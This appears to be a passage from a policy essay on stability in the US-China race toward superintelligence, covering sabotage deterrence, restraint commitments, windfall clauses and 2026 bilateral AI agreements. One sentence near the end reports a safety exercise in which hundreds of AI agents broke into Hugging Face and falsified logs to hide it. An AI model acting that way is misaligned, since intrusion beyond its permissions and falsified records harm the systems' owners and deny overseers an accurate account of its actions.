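A state that saw a rival approach this line would begin with mild measures and escalate if they failed. It could secretly sabotage a training run, then damage data centers through cyberattacks, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centers are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. The original proposal also recommends building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

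Critics doubt that states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, because much of DeepSeek's progress came from better algorithms. A state could also mistakenly attack a rival that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. Spies close enough to give a reliable warning could also steal the model, so the leader has good reason to keep them out.

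The red line for sabotage is unclear. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, notes that AI takes over research in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and no government has publicly called that a reason for sabotage.

Sabotage would also probably only delay a project. If a training run goes wrong, the developer can restart from an earlier saved version. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a developer's chips, a six-month training run would take about three weeks longer.

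In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a problem that better spying wouldn't solve. A state whose rivals threaten to sabotage its AI project is sure to lose the project if it gives in, but might keep it if the sabotage fails. It may as well continue, unless its rivals also threaten to punish it in some other way, which brings them closer to war.

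Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself. States will want to sabotage a rival that seems close to superintelligence, whatever doctrine they adopt, so they should discuss their limits beforehand. They add that a threat can work without an exact red line, as when the United States deters destructive cyberattacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a response. Delay can also help by giving states time to negotiate inspections.

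They are probably right that the temptation exists anyway, but that doesn't show that an open threat would make states safer. The threat also weakens as the leader gets stronger. A leader whose AI can find and repair security flaws will be harder to hack, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stop working, missiles will be the only option left. The follower therefore has a reason to act early, when it has the least evidence that an attack is necessary. Early intervention also worked better in RAND's economic simulations when AI was speeding up its own development, but bombing a data center is much riskier than the restrictions RAND tested.

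MIRI suggests setting the limit much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or at very large concentrations of compute. Inspectors could check these more easily than they could judge how much research a model does by itself. But states would then have to give up some useful AI as well as superintelligence, and so far neither the United States nor China seems willing to.

### Making an attack pointless

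Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse, hide and defend its data centers in case the other broke its word. Mazarr argues that MAIM is based on a misreading of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and strike back. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

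Hendrycks and Khoja object to hardening AI projects to the point where rivals see it as a serious escalation. If a leader is about to gain a decisive advantage, a well-protected data center removes its rivals' last chance to stop it. Mazarr isn't worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side control of everything. The choice between the two strategies therefore depends largely on how fast the transition is. Resilience is safer if the transition takes a decade, but if it takes a few months, resilience could protect the project that others most need to stop.

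Some of these measures would help a follower even in a fast transition. Better protection for its power grid, banks and nuclear command systems would leave the leader with fewer ways to coerce it, and wouldn't threaten anyone.

### How a leader could show restraint

The leader can also try to solve the commitment problem itself. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling", in the paper's terms). They don't assume that AI would give the United States a decisive advantage, since a rival might attack out of a mistaken belief that it would.

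In the simplest model, a leader that wants to dominate keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. In the earlier example that gain is 0.4, so a penalty of 0.4 is enough. But if AI makes the prize ten times as valuable, the gain rises to 4 and the same penalty is far too small. The leader's intentions can also change, because new officials take over or because power changes the existing ones.

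An expensive show of goodwill by the leader does little to reassure its rivals. A leader that secretly plans to dominate has even more to gain from calming them, so it would be willing to spend as much.

Patell and Guest discuss the following measures. The other columns assess whether a rival could verify them and whether they would last:

| Measure | What a rival could check | Would it bind a leader with a decisive advantage? |
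|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular diplomacy | What officials say | Hardly, because only the leader's reputation would suffer |
| Appointing officials known for restraint | Their past conduct | No, because they can leave or change their minds |
| More control by Congress over first strikes and secret weapons | The text of the law | Only if Congress found out in time |
| Training AI to respect other states' sovereignty | The published rules, but not every copy of the model | Only if nobody could retrain it |
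| Chips that block dangerous abilities | Perhaps the chips, once the technology exists | Only if the leader had no other chips |
| Keeping chips in a country the leader doesn't control | Their number and location | Until the leader could replace or seize them |
| Weapons that work only in defense | Their design, with intrusive inspections | Yes, if it had no other weapons |
| Automatic penalties for a first strike | The mechanism, with intrusive inspections | Until it built systems without them |

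A very powerful leader could ignore most of the measures that a rival can easily check. Laws on the use of force are an example. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An hour-long attack by AI systems might meet neither condition.

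Rules for a model's behavior could be a stronger safeguard, because an AI that refused to help dominate another country would stop its own government from using it to do so. But anyone who has the trained model can cheaply undo this training. To rely on such rules, a rival would also have to be sure that the leader had no secret model without them and that the restrained model wouldn't help build an unrestrained successor. The American government may not want such a model, as its dispute with Anthropic showed.

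Holding chips abroad is the best compromise between commitments a rival can check and commitments that would bind the leader. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for ordinary work. Inspectors could count the chips, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked another state. To deter a determined leader, however, the chips abroad would have to make up a large share of its compute. If only a fifth were abroad, the leader could break its promise not to attack and still keep the other four fifths.

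The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for an automatic penalty. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions came back. But Iran was much weaker than the states that punished it, whereas a leader in AI might be stronger than all of its rivals.

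Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are uncertain. Suppose the follower expects half of the prize if the leader leaves it alone and nothing if the leader dominates it. If it could get 0.4 of the prize by fighting now, the follower does better by waiting as long as it thinks the chance of domination is below 20%. For waiting to be the better choice, a follower that is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage must be more than 80% confident that the leader won't use that advantage.

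Now suppose the follower sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the leader gets one if it is. The chance of domination is then a quarter of the chance that the leader would use its advantage. The follower will wait even if it thinks the leader is 75% likely to use it:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 19%

Imperfect measures could therefore prevent a war while doubts about a decisive advantage remain. They would have to get much stronger as those doubts disappeared, but a leader may be least willing to accept limits when it is about to win.

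### Promises to share the gains

If the leader restrains itself, other actors survive but may be very poor by comparison. Under several proposals, developers would promise, before they know who will win, to share their profits or technology.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the best-known version in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A developer would sign a contract to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one of their illustrations, it would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion and a developer earns $5 trillion in a year, it owes:

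1% × $0.9 trillion + 20% × $4 trillion ≈ $0.81 trillion

This is about 16% of its profit, and promising it today costs the company almost nothing because the company may never earn so much. A court could enforce the contract as long as the state could still seize the company's assets. People in other countries would depend on the developer's home government, which might prefer to tax the profits and keep the money. The clause also doesn't limit military power.

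A company may change its promise to share a windfall long before the windfall arrives. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and said anything above the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it removed the caps and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%. Officials in Delaware and California negotiated conditions but allowed the change.

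OpenAI's 2018 charter goes further than sharing profits by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety, if that project comes close to building AGI first. The charter suggests this might apply once the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If every developer promised, as OpenAI's charter does, to stop competing with a leader that shares its values and start helping it, the leader would have less reason to neglect safety. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building the technology. OpenAI may still consider the promise binding, but its behavior shows no sign of that, since it competes hard with Anthropic, which says it puts safety first. A rival that wanted OpenAI's help would struggle to sue for it, because the charter isn't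 a contract. An agreement to stop competing could also break antitrust law.

The promise in OpenAI's charter to help a leading developer could matter just before the first system is built, when extra compute and researchers might let a careful leader slow down. Once the system exists, its builder would no longer need much help from OpenAI. It would then matter more whether the leader shares anything with the companies that helped it, and the charter doesn't require that.

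### A joint project

States could avoid some of these problems by building the system together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else.

A less demanding model is Intelsat, the international satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, so it kept control while sharing a technology in which it led. A leader in AI might accept similar terms, but those terms would leave the other members dependent on its goodwill.

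The location of the machines would matter more than the members' votes, because a country that hosted every data center and held the complete model could expel the other members once the system worked. To prevent this, the members could divide the chips and the parts of the model among several countries, so that none could run the system without the others. This resembles Fearon's remedy because the weaker members would hold some of the power themselves instead of relying on the leader's promise about how it will use that power.

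A joint project in which each member holds only some parts of the system would have serious weaknesses. A member could secretly copy the parts it lacked, and one careless member could delay safety work for everyone. The members would also have to verify that nobody was building a rival system outside the project, which is nearly as hard as monitoring rivals in a race. Such a project would be easiest to set up before anyone is clearly ahead, since a country that expects to win has little reason to join.

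### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump gave that reason in September 2026, just after a summit in Washington where he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump puts the American lead at a year or more and says, "I'm not looking to open it up." Most measurements suggest a lead of only several months.

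The White House calls its talks with China a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Despite the American name, the talks are about AI in general.

The planned US-China incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes a safety exercise in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If such agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a US attack. A quick warning from Washington could help, but a government that had launched a real attack would also call it an accident. Washington might have to support its warning with technical records,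 which could reveal how the model works.

The United States and China have agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither government said in September which incidents would count or what they would tell each other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents.

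By November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would help both countries avoid accidents without giving China the models, although a developer can also use a good test to find what to improve.

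Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only his account. Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

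A rival can't easily verify such a promise, because nobody outside an army can tell whether an officer studied an AI system's advice for an hour or approved it in two seconds. Even if both sides kept the promise, it would rule out only attacks that no person had ordered, so a president could still use a decisive advantage to threaten another country.

These agreements mainly reduce the risk of accidents and misunderstandings. They don't limit the American lead or give China a share of what that lead produces. New American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

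In terms of Fearon's problem, Trump has told the follower to expect no share of the leader's strength. So far this hasn't made a preventive attack look likely. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, and that they consider the wide use of AI as important as having the best model. A telephone line for accidents would do little to reassure Beijing if it came to believe, as Trump does, that the United States was far ahead, and also decided that such a lead could be decisive.
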